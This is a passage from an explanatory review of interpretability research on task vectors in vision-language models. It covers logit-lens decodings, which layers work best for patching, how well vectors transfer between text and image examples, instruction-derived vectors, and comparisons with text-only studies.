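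So the early layers appear to hold different content under a different lens. Both results are consistent with a hidden state that has taken in little of the prompt, but the name "input phase" depends on using the logit lens.

The tuned lens would be a poor tool for checking the task phase, however. It is trained to predict the model's final output, so it would tend to decode a hidden state that encodes "city" into likely city names, and "headquarters" might disappear. Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens for a similar reason. They wanted to know whether Llama 2 uses English internally before producing Chinese, and a lens trained on the Chinese output would have hidden the English words they were looking for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the tuned lens as skipping intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

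Both lenses miss information that does not directly affect the next token. A hidden state can contain information that only later layers use, in directions that the output layer ignores. Wendler and colleagues estimated how much of the hidden state lies close to the output tokens in the 80-layer Llama 2 70B, using a scale on which a typical token scores 100%. The hidden states stayed at around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to about 30%. The logit lens therefore misses a large part of the hidden state in most layers.

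Vectors that don't decode to anything sensible can still change what a model does. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks on six text-only models. It took the difference between the average hidden states with and without examples and added it to the hidden states of new prompts. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked even though the logit lens rarely or never found the correct answer among the top ten tokens at any layer. The opposite happened in only 3. Some vectors with an accuracy above 90% decoded to incoherent tokens. They worked best when added at layers 2 to 8, while the answers became readable only at layers 28 to 32.

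This suggests that a task could be present in the delimiter long before "headquarters" appears. But the result applies only partly to VLMs. Nadaf added the vectors at up to five times their original strength and kept the best setting, whereas Luo and colleagues overwrite the hidden state with an unscaled vector. All of his prompts name the task, with phrases such as "The opposite of", so the vector doesn't have to supply the task by itself and may partly convey the expected form of the answer. He also searched the hidden states for the correct answer, not for a word that describes the task.

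### Where patching succeeds

The search for the best patching layer gives evidence about the phases without relying on any lens. Luo and colleagues selected layer 15 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5 (about 47% of the way through the network), layer 16 of 32 in Idefics2 (50%) and layer 23 of 36 in Mantis-Fuyu (about 64%).

In Idefics2, the best layer is where the input phase ends and the task phase begins, as expected if the phases are real. A vector from an early layer contains little information about the task, and the later layers cannot recover the task from the query's prompt, because it contains no examples. A vector from one of the last layers already encodes the answer to a different query, and few layers remain to process the new image and compute its answer.

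For the two country tasks and the two animal tasks, accuracy has a single sharp peak, which is narrower than the task phase of about 13 layers. Towards the end of the task phase, the hidden state may still decode to "headquarters" although patching no longer works well, probably because the model has to combine the task with the query well before the last layers.

On the two food tasks, performance peaks and then plateaus, so vectors from late layers still work fairly well. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the small number of possible answers, which is also why always giving the most common answer scores higher on these two tasks than on the others. A late vector that already encodes "green" can score well without conveying the task, so good results from late layers are weak evidence of a task representation here.

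The peak comes later in Mantis-Fuyu, the only early-fusion model. Its task phase may also start later, but Luo and colleagues decoded the delimiter token only in Idefics2. Mantis-Fuyu also differs from the other models in its training data and number of layers, so early fusion is only one possible reason for the later peak.

### Similar stages in text-only models

Researchers had already described processing in stages in text-only models, and the closest match in timing comes from Wendler and colleagues. In Llama 2 70B, the nearly flat distribution lasts from layer 1 to 40, then English words lead from layer 41 to 70 and Chinese words from layer 71 to 80. These ranges cover 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the network, close to the 50%, 40% and 10% in Idefics2. Wendler and colleagues also found initial signs of the same behaviour in Mistral 7B, which belongs to the same family as the language model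 inside Idefics2.

But the middle layers contain different things in the two cases. When Llama 2 translates the French "fleur" into Chinese, its middle layers decode to "flower", the correct answer in the wrong language. In the capital task, the middle layers of Idefics2 decode to a category, and the specific city appears in later layers. Wendler and colleagues argue that the middle layers work with concepts that are independent of language, though closer to English words than to those of other languages. The decodings from Idefics2 fit that idea, since "cidade", the Portuguese word for "city", appears next to the English one. The similar proportions could mean that, in general, the first half of the layers builds up context and the second half turns it into a word.

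Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found a different order in the capital task in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They gave GPT2-Medium one question and answer about the capital of Somalia, then asked for the capital of Poland. The first 12 of the 24 layers decoded to nonsense. "Poland" then became the top token, until "Warsaw" abruptly replaced it at layer 19 and remained on top through the last layer. The researchers call these two steps argument formation and function application, where the argument is the country and the function maps it to its capital.

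GPT2-Medium therefore holds the country's name at the stage where Idefics2 holds a word for the task. The prompts may explain some of this difference, because Merullo and colleagues named the task in the question, while Idefics2 had to infer it from examples. The methods could also miss a country's name in Idefics2, because none of the three curves tracks country names and averaging over runs with different countries dilutes each one. The counts of top tokens would reveal a stage where country names usually rank first, but the published description of the middle layers mentions only task summaries.

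Merullo and colleagues also tested the function directly. They saved the vector that the feedforward network in layer 19 adds to the hidden state when "Poland" turns into "Warsaw". They then replaced the feedforward outputs of layers 18 to 23 with this vector while the model processed a meaningless repetition of "table mug free China". The prompt contains no request for a capital, but the vector made "Beijing" the top prediction. Over all countries, the capital rose from about 10th to 3rd place on average and came first in 21.3% of cases. A vector can thus act as a function that the model applies to whatever argument is present, as patching is supposed to work, but in about 37% of cases the vector had no real effect.

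This pattern appeared only in some tasks. When the prompt already contained the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", "Warsaw" appeared without the "Poland" stage before it. The pattern was also absent when several inputs shared an answer. Food-Color has both properties to some extent, because many foods are green and the right colour is often among the example answers. If Idefics2 works similarly, it is not surprising that its middle layers decode to colours for this task.

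Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied what layers do by deleting single layers and swapping adjacent ones. GPT-2 and Pythia models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy when these changes were made in the middle layers. Deleting or swapping the first layer severely damaged performance, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia. From this and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that the model works in four stages: it joins pieces of words into units, builds features of the context, turns those features into candidate predictions, and sharpens the final prediction. Function vectors and similar interventions work best in the second stage, which ends around the middle of the network. The logit lens shows almost no progress towards the answer before that point.

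By that account, a task vector should form before the output layer can decode it, so Idefics2 probably identifies the task partly during what looks like its input phase. Lad and colleagues warn that their stages overlap and describe an average over many tokens, and that the model may process particular kinds of token differently. The 50% and 90% boundaries in Idefics2 need the same caution, especially because they come from a plot of three chosen tokens.

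More recently, Gupta and colleagues used patching to confirm what a lens showed. They gave text-only models tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as the letters A to D or the words "positive" and "negative". In the first half of the layers, all the permitted answers rose to the top of the tuned lens's predictions. In the second half, their order changed until one ranked first. Gupta and colleagues then saved a hidden state while Pythia 6.9B judged the sentiment of a sentence, and patched it into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a layer beyond the transition between the two stages. The change came at about the layer that the tuned lens had predicted.

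The list of colours for Food-Color looks like such a set of permitted answers. "Headquarters" and "city" could likewise indicate the permitted answers for capitals, which are too numerous for any one to stand out. On this reading, the middle layers of Idefics2 narrow down the kind of answer, and a word for the task appears only when the vocabulary has a good name for that kind. Gupta and colleagues' patching experiment doesn't show whether the hidden state contains more than this, because a vector that encoded only the permitted answers would have produced the same switch from letters to "positive" and "negative".

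## Transfer between text examples and image examples

In Luo and colleagues' main experiment, a model receives text examples of a task and then performs it on an image. All three models were more accurate when the researchers patched in the task vector than when they put the examples in the prompt. The table shows average accuracy over the six tasks, with image examples for comparison. Values for image examples are missing for LLaVA-1.5 because it can't learn from them.

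| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image query alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Always the most common answer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Text examples, prompted | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Text examples, patched | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Image examples, prompted | – | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Image examples, patched | – | 0.20 | 0.31 |

With text examples, patching improved on prompting by 14 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5, 22 in Mantis-Fuyu and 33 in Idefics2. Each average covers 600 test queries, so its standard error is at most about 2 percentage points, and even the smallest gain is too large to be noise. Prompting barely beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer in LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2, and fell below that baseline in Mantis-Fuyu.

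The gain from patching varies across tasks. In LLaVA-1.5, prompting scored slightly higher than patching on Animal-Young (0.23 against 0.18) and Food-Flavor (0.37 against 0.31). On both tasks, patching only matched the score from always giving the most common answer, so these results give no evidence that the patched vector conveyed the task. The capitals and Latin names tasks, where that baseline is zero, provide much stronger evidence. Patching scored 0.31 and 0.26 on them in LLaVA-1.5, while prompting scored 0.02 and 0.03.

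### How prompting fails

The typical error is to name what the picture shows. In one test, Luo and colleagues gave Idefics2 a picture of a capybara, using as examples five animals with their Latin names, from the cheetah to the Eurasian red squirrel. Without the examples, the model output "Capybara". With the examples in the prompt, it output the same answer, then generated a new question about a coyote. With the patched vector, it output "Hydrochoerus hydrochaeris".

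In another case, the examples were five foods with their colours, and the query was an image of a Romanesco cauliflower. The model answered "Romanesco" when prompted with the examples and "green" when patched with the task vector. This is weaker evidence for the vector because three of the five example foods were green.

Luo and colleagues note that the prompted results look much like those for the image alone, and suggest that the model may be ignoring the text before the image. The results for single tasks only partly support this. LLaVA-1.5 gets no food colours right from the image alone, but 28% with text examples in the prompt. Always giving the most common colour would score 24%, so the model may have learned only what kind of answer to give, but the examples did affect its output. In Idefics2, prompting raises accuracy on Latin names from 3% to 41%, not far below the 48% for patching.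 Prompting therefore failed on the capybara in a task where it usually works about as well as patching. On capitals, prompting reaches only 11%, compared with 61% for patching.

### Behind the averages in Idefics2

Of the three models, only Idefics2 learns well from image examples, so it offers the fairest comparison between text and image examples. The table shows its accuracy on image queries for each task.

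| Task | Text, prompted | Text, patched | Image, prompted | Image, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country-Capital | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Country-Currency | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Animal-Latin | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Animal-Young | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Food-Color | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Food-Flavor | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

Patched text examples score 0.51 on average, compared with 0.43 for prompted image examples. This lead comes from one task, Animal-Young, where the scores are 0.62 and 0.12. Without that task, the averages are 0.48 and 0.49. Image examples score higher on capitals (0.71 against 0.61) and currencies (0.57 against 0.40). With 100 queries per task, the difference between two methods on a single task has a standard error of up to about 0.07, so only the gaps on currencies and Animal-Young are clearly larger than chance would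 produce.

Luo and colleagues claim in the paper that text examples can outperform image examples, but on their project page they write that text examples "can be just as useful". The project page's wording fits the Idefics2 results better. In Mantis-Fuyu, patched text examples score highest on every task, but image examples, whether prompted or patched, help that model so little that they are easy to outperform.

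Patching has a large advantage over prompting only when text examples precede an image query, which suggests that something goes wrong in that kind of prompt in particular. When both the examples and the query are images, Idefics2's accuracy is 0.43 with prompting and 0.31 with patching, while Mantis-Fuyu scores about the same with the two methods, at 0.18 and 0.20. Patching also fell somewhat short of ordinary in-context learning in the text-only models that Hendel and colleagues studied.

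### All four combinations

Luo and colleagues also patched vectors into text queries, such as a country's name instead of its flag. The examples and the query can each be text or an image, which gives four combinations. All values in the next table come from patching.

| Examples → query | LLaVA-1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text → text | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Text → image | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
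| Image → text | – | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Image → image | – | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Text vectors outperform image vectors on both image and text queries. In Mantis-Fuyu, the gap is 11 points on image queries and 9 on text queries. In Idefics2, it is 20 and 23 points, and the Animal-Young task accounts for only part of this. Without that task, text vectors still lead by 0.48 to 0.37 on image queries and by 0.67 to 0.50 on text queries.

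Text queries are also easier than image queries, whichever vector the model receives. In LLaVA-1.5, the vector from text examples of capitals gives an accuracy of 0.97 on country names and 0.31 on flags. Since the vector is the same, the loss must come from the query. Perhaps the model doesn't recognise the flag, or recognises it but can't retrieve the capital. There are a few exceptions, such as food colours in Mantis-Fuyu, where the text vector works better on pictures (0.51) than on names (0.28), probably because a picture of a lime shows its colour, while the model has to recall it from the word "lime".

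These four averages can be used to test whether the representation is shared, though the paper doesn't spell out this test. If a VLM had one representation of the task for text and another for images, vectors should work best when the examples and the query have the same modality. In Idefics2, the two same-modality combinations average 0.48 and the two cross-modal ones 0.46. In Mantis-Fuyu, they average 0.27 and 0.28. Vectors from image examples in Idefics2 work better on text queries (0.42) than on image queries (0.31). Performance depends on how good the vector is and how hard the query is, and matching their modalities adds almost nothing.

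In Idefics2, same-modality combinations score about 4 to 7 points higher than cross-modality ones on capitals, currencies, Latin names and food colours, and 4 or 5 points lower on the other two tasks. So a small part of the vector may be specific to one modality. The comparison also does not show whether the shared part encodes more than the type of answer.

### Why text examples give better vectors

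Luo and colleagues propose that image examples require an extra step. To learn from a flag labelled "Euro", the model must recognise the country before it can infer that the label is the country's currency, whereas a text example names the country directly. If the model fails to recognise some of the flags, their labels have no clear connection to the inputs, and the resulting vector is noisier. In the 2024 version of the paper, they also suggest that VLM training is more centred on text, which could favour text examples even where recognition is easy.

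The recognition step is a plausible reason for the moderate gaps on most tasks, but it can't explain Animal-Young. Image vectors for that task score 0.03 on images and 0.04 on text in Idefics2, while image vectors for Latin names score 0.40 and 0.58. Both tasks use pictures of animals, and giving the Latin name requires identifying the animal at least as precisely as giving the word for its young, so a model that recognises the animals well enough for the first task should also do so for the second. The image examples may instead be ambiguous. A picture of a dolphin labelled "calf" could pass for a picture with an ordinary caption, so the model may infer that it should name what it sees. The text example "Common Dolphin : calf" doesn't allow that reading. Looking at the wrong answers would test this explanation, since most of them should then be names of the pictured animals.

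Some researchers doubt that VLMs learn much from the pictures in their examples. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) cites several studies which found that text, prompt format and other cues account for most of this learning, and that copying or majority voting can produce apparent gains. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) concludes from attention maps that the models it evaluated rely mainly on the text in the prompt. If Idefics2 makes little use of the pictures, its image vectors would depend mostly on the written answers. That could be enough for capitals, where the answers make the task fairly obvious, but answers like "calf" and "pup" are less clear about what the model should do with a picture.

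### Logos, cartoons and memes

The recognition hypothesis predicts that image examples should do better when the recognition problem lies in the text. Luo and colleagues built such cases from descriptions of things that people usually know by sight. The query describes a logo, a cartoon character or a meme, and the model has to name it. The text examples are descriptions of the same kind, and the image examples show the thing itself. These are the outputs for three queries:

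| Query describes | Text, prompted | Image, prompted | Image, patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter P shaped like a pushpin | Pinterest | Mapquest | Pinterest |
| A pink starfish in green and purple trousers | SpongeBob | Plankton | Patrick Star |
| An unhappy cat with blue eyes | Garfield | Grumpy Cat | Grumpy Cat |

The patched image vector gives the right answer each time, while each form of prompting fails twice. The wrong answers are of the right kind, since Mapquest is a company and Plankton is a character from the same cartoon as Patrick Star. Luo and colleagues suggest that the prompted model may ignore the description or the example images and produce some name from the right domain.

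These three selected queries have no accuracy figure, so they only illustrate the idea. They also leave out the most informative comparison, a vector patched from the text descriptions, so they don't show that images give a better vector than text, even in cases chosen to favour images. In 2024, Luo and colleagues acknowledged that they had found quantitative improvements only for transfer from text to images, and called for a larger test set of descriptions and visual concepts.

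Tasks that depend on fine visual detail would suit such a test well. According to *Instruction Distillation* (2026), image examples clearly improve on zero-shot prompting in fine-grained classification, and examples that look similar to the query help more than random ones. A text example that gives only a name would leave out the detail that distinguishes the classes.

### Questions about photographs

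Besides the six designed tasks, Luo and colleagues built three from VQAv2, a dataset of questions and answers about photographs. They chose questions that occur with many images: "What kind of food is this?", "What colour is the man's shirt?" and "What is the man holding?" They removed the question and kept only the image and answer, so the model had to infer the question from the examples. For the text examples, they replaced each photograph with a detailed description generated by another VLM, LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Each task had 30 validation and 100 test items, and all the queries were images. They report results only for Idefics2.

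| Method | Food | Shirt colour | Held object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image query alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Text examples, prompted | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Text examples, patched | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Image examples, prompted | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Image examples, patched | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

Here, prompting with text examples beats both methods that use image examples, and patching adds only 6 points. The standard error of that difference is up to about 4 points, so the advantage of patching is uncertain, although it appears in all three tasks. The published results also don't include a baseline that always gives the most common answer. If one kind of food is much more common than the others in the photographs, part of the 0.93 could come from guessing it.

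The success of text prompting is evidence against a general inability to apply text examples to images. The failures may instead depend on the form of the text examples. In the capital task, each text example has a country's name where the query has a flag. When Idefics2 answers "France", it gives the word that would replace the flag in a text query. With long descriptions, the model has no such short word to give, so it may be more likely to go on to the actual answer. One could test this by describing the flags in the six original tasks, for example "three vertical stripes, blue, white and red : Paris". If prompting then worked, the short names would be the cause of the failures.

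The VQAv2 results also fit the recognition hypothesis. A description of a photograph may already mention a pizza or a red shirt, so the model only has to find the answer in the text. With an image example, it has to recognise the object and work out which part of the scene the label refers to.

### A change of template

Luo and colleagues also repeated the six tasks with the chat template recommended for Idefics2, which replaces "Q" and "A" with "User" and "Assistant" and adds a marker at the end of each turn. The averages for text examples hardly changed, with patching rising from 0.51 to 0.54 and prompting falling from 0.18 to 0.15. Prompting with image examples stayed about the same, at 0.44.

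Average accuracy when patching with image examples fell from 0.31 to 0.22, but accuracy on individual tasks changed greatly in both directions. Accuracy on capitals rose from 0.58 to 0.78, the highest of any method with this template. It fell from 0.32 to 0.09 on currencies, from 0.39 to 0.02 on food colours, and from 0.17 to 0.01 on flavours. The food colour score is far below the 0.24 that always giving the most common colour would achieve. The vector may have made the model start with a word such as "The", which the scoring would count as an error even if the right colour followed. Whatever the cause, image vectors depend on the template much more than text vectors do, so a single template is a poor basis for ranking the two.

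Patched text examples also score higher on average than prompted image examples, 0.54 to 0.44, but again mostly because of Animal-Young. Without that task, the averages are 0.52 and 0.50.

### Two explanations for the prompting failure

In the 2025 paper, Luo and colleagues argue that the prompted model has the task vector but doesn't apply it. Because of causal masking, the colon in the last example holds the same vector whether or not an image comes next. The model then has to move this information to the colon after the image, and it seems to fail at this step. Patching bypasses the step by inserting the vector directly at that colon.

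In the 2024 version, Luo and colleagues instead suggested that the mix of text examples and an image query is relatively unlike the training data. Both explanations can be true, since the earlier one places the failure between the examples and the final colon, and this one gives a possible reason for it.

Some evidence suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the whole explanation. Idefics2 was trained on documents that mix images and text, and *What do vision-language models see in the context?* found that such training improves in-context learning. Yet Idefics2 and LLaVA-1.5, which can't use image examples, both score 0.18 when prompted with text examples. The VQAv2 prompts also place text examples before an image query, and they work. A particular pattern, such as a list of names followed by a picture, may still be unfamiliar to the model.

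Results from newer models give some support to the idea that the model forms the task but fails to apply it. Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, report that Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3 infer the task from image examples but don't reliably transfer it to the query.

Three experiments would help to separate the explanations:

1. Prompt the model with text examples and an image query, save the hidden state of the final colon at the usual patching layer, and patch it into a new image query without examples. If the model performs the task on the new image, the vector did reach the final colon, and the failure happens in later layers. If it doesn't, the information was probably lost on the way.
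2. Train the model briefly on mixed prompts for unrelated tasks, and train a second copy on the same number of text-only prompts. If prompting on the six tasks improves only in the first copy, unfamiliar prompts were an important cause.
3. Patch a vector from the same five examples that are in the prompt. This would remove the advantage that patching gets from averaging over 30 prompts.

### Results from newer models

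The models in these experiments are old for the field. LLaVA-1.5 and Fuyu-8B date from 2023, and Mantis-Fuyu and Idefics2 date from 2024. As of October 2026, no one seems to have directly replicated the experiments on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer results concern concepts such as emotion or size, and come from adding vectors to hidden states instead of overwriting them.

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* tests eight concepts in UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, three models that generate images as well as text. The researchers derived each vector from 100 pairs of inputs, such as a happy and a sad person, and measured how much of the effect survives when the vector comes from the other modality:

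recovery = effect of the transferred vector / effect of a vector from the target modality

A recovery of 1 means that the transferred vector works as well as one made from the target modality. In the middle layers of UniAR, recovery averages 0.84 from text to images and 0.74 from images to text. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, it averages 1.10 and 1.20 from text to images, so text vectors change the generated images more effectively than image vectors do. Text vectors also work better than image vectors on image queries in Idefics2.

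The likely reason is that the image vectors in Emu3.5 and Liquid are weak. On a scale from 0 to 1, they score 0.44 and 0.43 on images, compared with 0.83 in UniAR, whose image tokens come from an encoder aligned with language. The extraction method may also favour text, because a text vector comes from the one token that names the concept, while an image vector averages over all the tokens of a picture, most of which may have little to do with the concept. Transfer also depends on the concept. For size, recovery averages 1.12 from text to images but only 0.32 in the other direction, and vectors for left and right fail in almost every setting.

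Text vectors for emotions also work on images in VLMs that generate only text. For Qwen3-VL, *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* reports that text vectors raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.77 on a second set of face photographs, close to the effect of the image vectors. Text and image vectors also had comparable effects in InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3. So transfer from text to images is not limited to models from 2023 and 2024. Neither of these studies compares a vector with examples in the prompt, and it remains unknown whether newer VLMs still name what is in the picture instead of applying the task.

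## Task vectors from instructions, compared with those from examples

A user can state the task instead of giving examples. Luo and colleagues extracted task vectors from short instructions such as "The capital city of the country:" and patched them into image queries. In Idefics2, these vectors work about as well as vectors from five text examples. Unlike text and image examples, an instruction contains no written answers, so this result is evidence that the hidden state can hold more than a summary of such answers.

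### From an instruction to a vector

The procedure again takes two runs. In the first, the model receives only the instruction, without examples, a query or the "Q:" and "A:" template. All six instructions end in a colon, and Luo and colleagues save the hidden state of this token as the task vector. In the second, they patch the vector into the colon after "A" in the image query. For a picture of a kangaroo, Idefics2 answers "A kangaroo" without the patch and "joey" with the vector from "The term for the baby of the animal:". For an elephant, the vector from the Latin name instruction changes the answer from "Elephant" to "Elephas maximus".

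An instruction contains no examples, so its task vector can't carry over the last example's input, such as "South Korea", as a vector from examples might. One short run is also enough, because there are no different sets of examples to average over. But Luo and colleagues wrote only one instruction per task, so the results may depend on the wording.

The table shows the accuracy of these vectors on image queries in Idefics2. The columns for one and two swaps come from a test with typos. The last two columns repeat earlier results for comparison.

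| Task | Instruction | One swap | Two swaps | Text examples, patched | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country-Capital | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Country-Currency | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Animal-Latin | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Animal-Young | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Food-Color | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Food-Flavor | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
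| Average | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.14 |

The instruction vectors score 0.39 on average, below the 0.51 for text examples but above the 0.31 for patched image examples. They work well on capitals and Latin names, where guessing a common answer never helps. On food flavours, they do no better than always giving the most common answer. On Animal-Young, the instruction vector scores 0.44, compared with 0.03 for image examples. This fits the idea that the image examples are ambiguous, because the instruction states the relation outright.

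The gap between 0.39 and 0.51 doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that instructions match five examples, because the 0.51 comes from vectors averaged over 30 prompts, while the claim is about vectors from only five examples. Luo and colleagues also ignored letter case in the five-example comparison, since examples show whether to write "calf" or "Calf" and an instruction doesn't. They describe this scoring as an exception, so the 0.39 probably counts answers with the wrong case as errors.

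### Typos and decodings

Luo and colleagues made the typos by randomly swapping neighbouring letters within words. Average accuracy fell from 0.39 to 0.37 with one swap and 0.35 with two. The whole decline comes from currencies and flavours. Average accuracy on the other four tasks was 0.46 without typos, 0.50 with one swap and 0.47 with two, so the typos did them no measurable harm. The flavour vector's accuracy was already low, and two swaps reduced it to 0.08. Since the instructions are only five to ten words long, a swap can easily alter an important word such as "flavor".

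The logit lens gives readable words for five of the six instructions:

| Task | Instruction | Most probable tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Country-Capital | The capital city of the country: | city, GU, vik, cities, headquarters |
| Country-Currency | The last word of the official currency of the country: | itos, four non-words |
| Animal-Latin | The scientific name of the animal's species in latin: | species, genus, animals, american, (non-word) |
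| Animal-Young | The term for the baby of the animal: | baby, babies, bach, called, (non-word) |
| Food-Color | The color of the food: | colors, color, colour, ETH, ilo |
| Food-Flavor | The flavor descriptor of the food: | taste, tastes, arom, food, flavor |

Many of these words already appear in the instructions, so decoding "city" or "color" may only show that the hidden state retains part of the prompt. "Headquarters", "genus" and "taste" don't appear there, so they are better evidence that the hidden state summarises the task. "Headquarters" and "genus" are also among the top tokens for text examples of the same tasks, which is some evidence that the two kinds of vector overlap. The food colour vectors differ more, since the one from the instruction decodes to "color" and the one from examples decodes to individual colours such as green and yellow.

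The currency vector doesn't decode to a sensible word, even though its instruction contains the word "currency". It still raises accuracy from 0.00 to 0.22, above the 0.12 from always giving the most common answer. As in Nadaf's text-only experiments, a vector can affect the answer without being readable. The phrase "the last word of" in the instruction may contribute to the difficulty. Luo and colleagues needed it because their labels leave out the country, a convention that examples show directly but an instruction has to describe.

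### Averaging the two vectors

Luo and colleagues also combined the two kinds of vector by averaging them number by number:

v = (v_instruction + v_examples) / 2

Luo and colleagues patched the average vector, v, into the image query in the same way as a single vector. With five examples, the average improved on the example vector by 18%. This probably means 18 percentage points rather than a relative gain, since they usually give differences in percentage points.

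They suggest that the two vectors complement each other. The instruction defines the task generally, without depending on which examples are in the prompt, while the examples clarify the format of the answer. Format affects the score even when letter case is ignored, since an answer that starts with "The" is marked wrong.

The average could also work better simply because it contains less noise. Suppose both vectors contain the same task representation s, plus unrelated parts i and e:

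v_instruction = s + i

v_examples = s + e

v = s + (i + e) / 2

The average keeps all of s. If i and e have the same length and are at right angles, the unwanted part (i + e) / 2 is about 71% as long as e. Averaging could therefore produce the improvement even if the instruction adds nothing about the task that the examples lack. A useful control would average two vectors from separate sets of five examples. If that gave the same gain, noise reduction would be enough to explain it.

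Averaging also reduced the variation between random seeds. Part of this reduction is arithmetic. The instruction vector is the same for every seed, so changing the examples moves the average only half as far as it moves the example vector.

### When the patched task conflicts with the prompt

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues gave the model one task in the prompt and patched in a vector from an instruction for a different task. A company might do this when a user's request conflicts with its general rules. Companies usually enforce such rules with a general instruction that precedes the user's request, called a system prompt, so Luo and colleagues compared patching with using a system prompt.

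They tested four kinds of conflict:

- **Semantic:** two questions about the same photograph, such as the colour of an umbrella and what a sign says (1,000 cases from VQAv2).
- **Syntax:** two formats, chosen from capital letters, quotation marks and JSON, a structured data format (the same 1,000 images).
- **Creative generation:** two creative requests, such as a book title and a name for the main character (the same 1,000 images).
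- **Factual recall:** two questions that require outside knowledge, such as which culture a food comes from (148 images from two other question datasets).

The table shows how often the answer attempted the new task.

| Method | Semantic | Syntax | Creative | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task alone | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| With system prompt | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| With patched instruction | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

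Patching beat the system prompt in all four settings, by 10 points for syntax and 27 to 59 points for the others. The system prompt had almost no effect except on syntax, so it is a weak comparison in the other three settings. Luo and colleagues attribute the system prompt's better result on syntax to the way formats can often be combined. For example, an answer can be in both capitals and quotation marks.

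These scores come from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which judged whether each output attempted to answer the first question, the second, both or neither, but not whether the answer was correct. Luo and colleagues told it to accept ungrammatical or cut-off answers, and they counted "both" as a success. A wrong reading of the sign would therefore count, and so would an answer that gave the umbrella's colour before reading the sign. The researchers also warn that switching a model to a new task often reduces its accuracy.

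The first row of the table indicates the grading error, since GPT-4o judged that 8% to 15% of answers attempted a task the model had never received. This probably happened because some answers fit both questions. Even with this generous grading, GPT-4o found no attempt at the new task after patching in 64% of the semantic conflicts and 58% of the factual ones.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Luo and colleagues observed that patching fails when the patched task is harder than the one in the prompt. In their example, the prompt contains a question about the colour of a van in a picture, and the patched vector comes from a question about its manufacturer. The model answers "It is blue" without the patch and "blue and white" with it. VLM training includes a lot of colour identification but few car logos. The patch worked in easier conflicts, such as when the prompt contained a question about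 what was on top of the meat and a vector from "What is the green vegetable" changed the answer from "Sauce" to "broccoli".

The remark about difficulty is based on a few selected cases, and the 2025 paper does not test it separately. But it is plausible, because patching leaves the original question in the prompt, where the later layers can still access it. If the model can't carry out the patched task, it may answer that question instead.

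### Different attention heads in text-only models

The main evidence against a single task representation comes from Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They compared instructions and examples in text-only models using function vectors, which Todd and colleagues build from the outputs of a few attention heads. If instructions and examples led to the same internal process, the method should select roughly the same heads for both.

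Todd and colleagues select the heads with prompts in which they have shuffled the answers. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues adapted the method:

1. A larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, wrote many short and long instructions for each task. For each tested model, the researchers kept the five that gave the highest accuracy.
2. They ran the model on these instructions followed by a query and averaged each head's output at the last token over 100 prompts.
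3. They replaced the instruction with uninformative text of similar length and probability. They used three kinds of text: random tokens, passages from Wikipedia and instructions for other tasks.
4. From there they followed the original procedure, with the uninformative text in place of the shuffled examples, and kept the 20 heads with the largest effects.

They also built function vectors from examples, using the original method. They studied 12 models from the Llama and OLMo-2 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 50 tasks that included capitals, antonyms, translation and choosing an item from a list. Several models had two versions, a base model trained only to predict text and a post-trained model also trained to follow instructions.

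In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on queries without an instruction from below 20% to above 50%. This is still well below the roughly 83% to 85% that the post-trained Llama models reached with the instructions in the prompt. The vectors were more effective in post-trained models than in base models.

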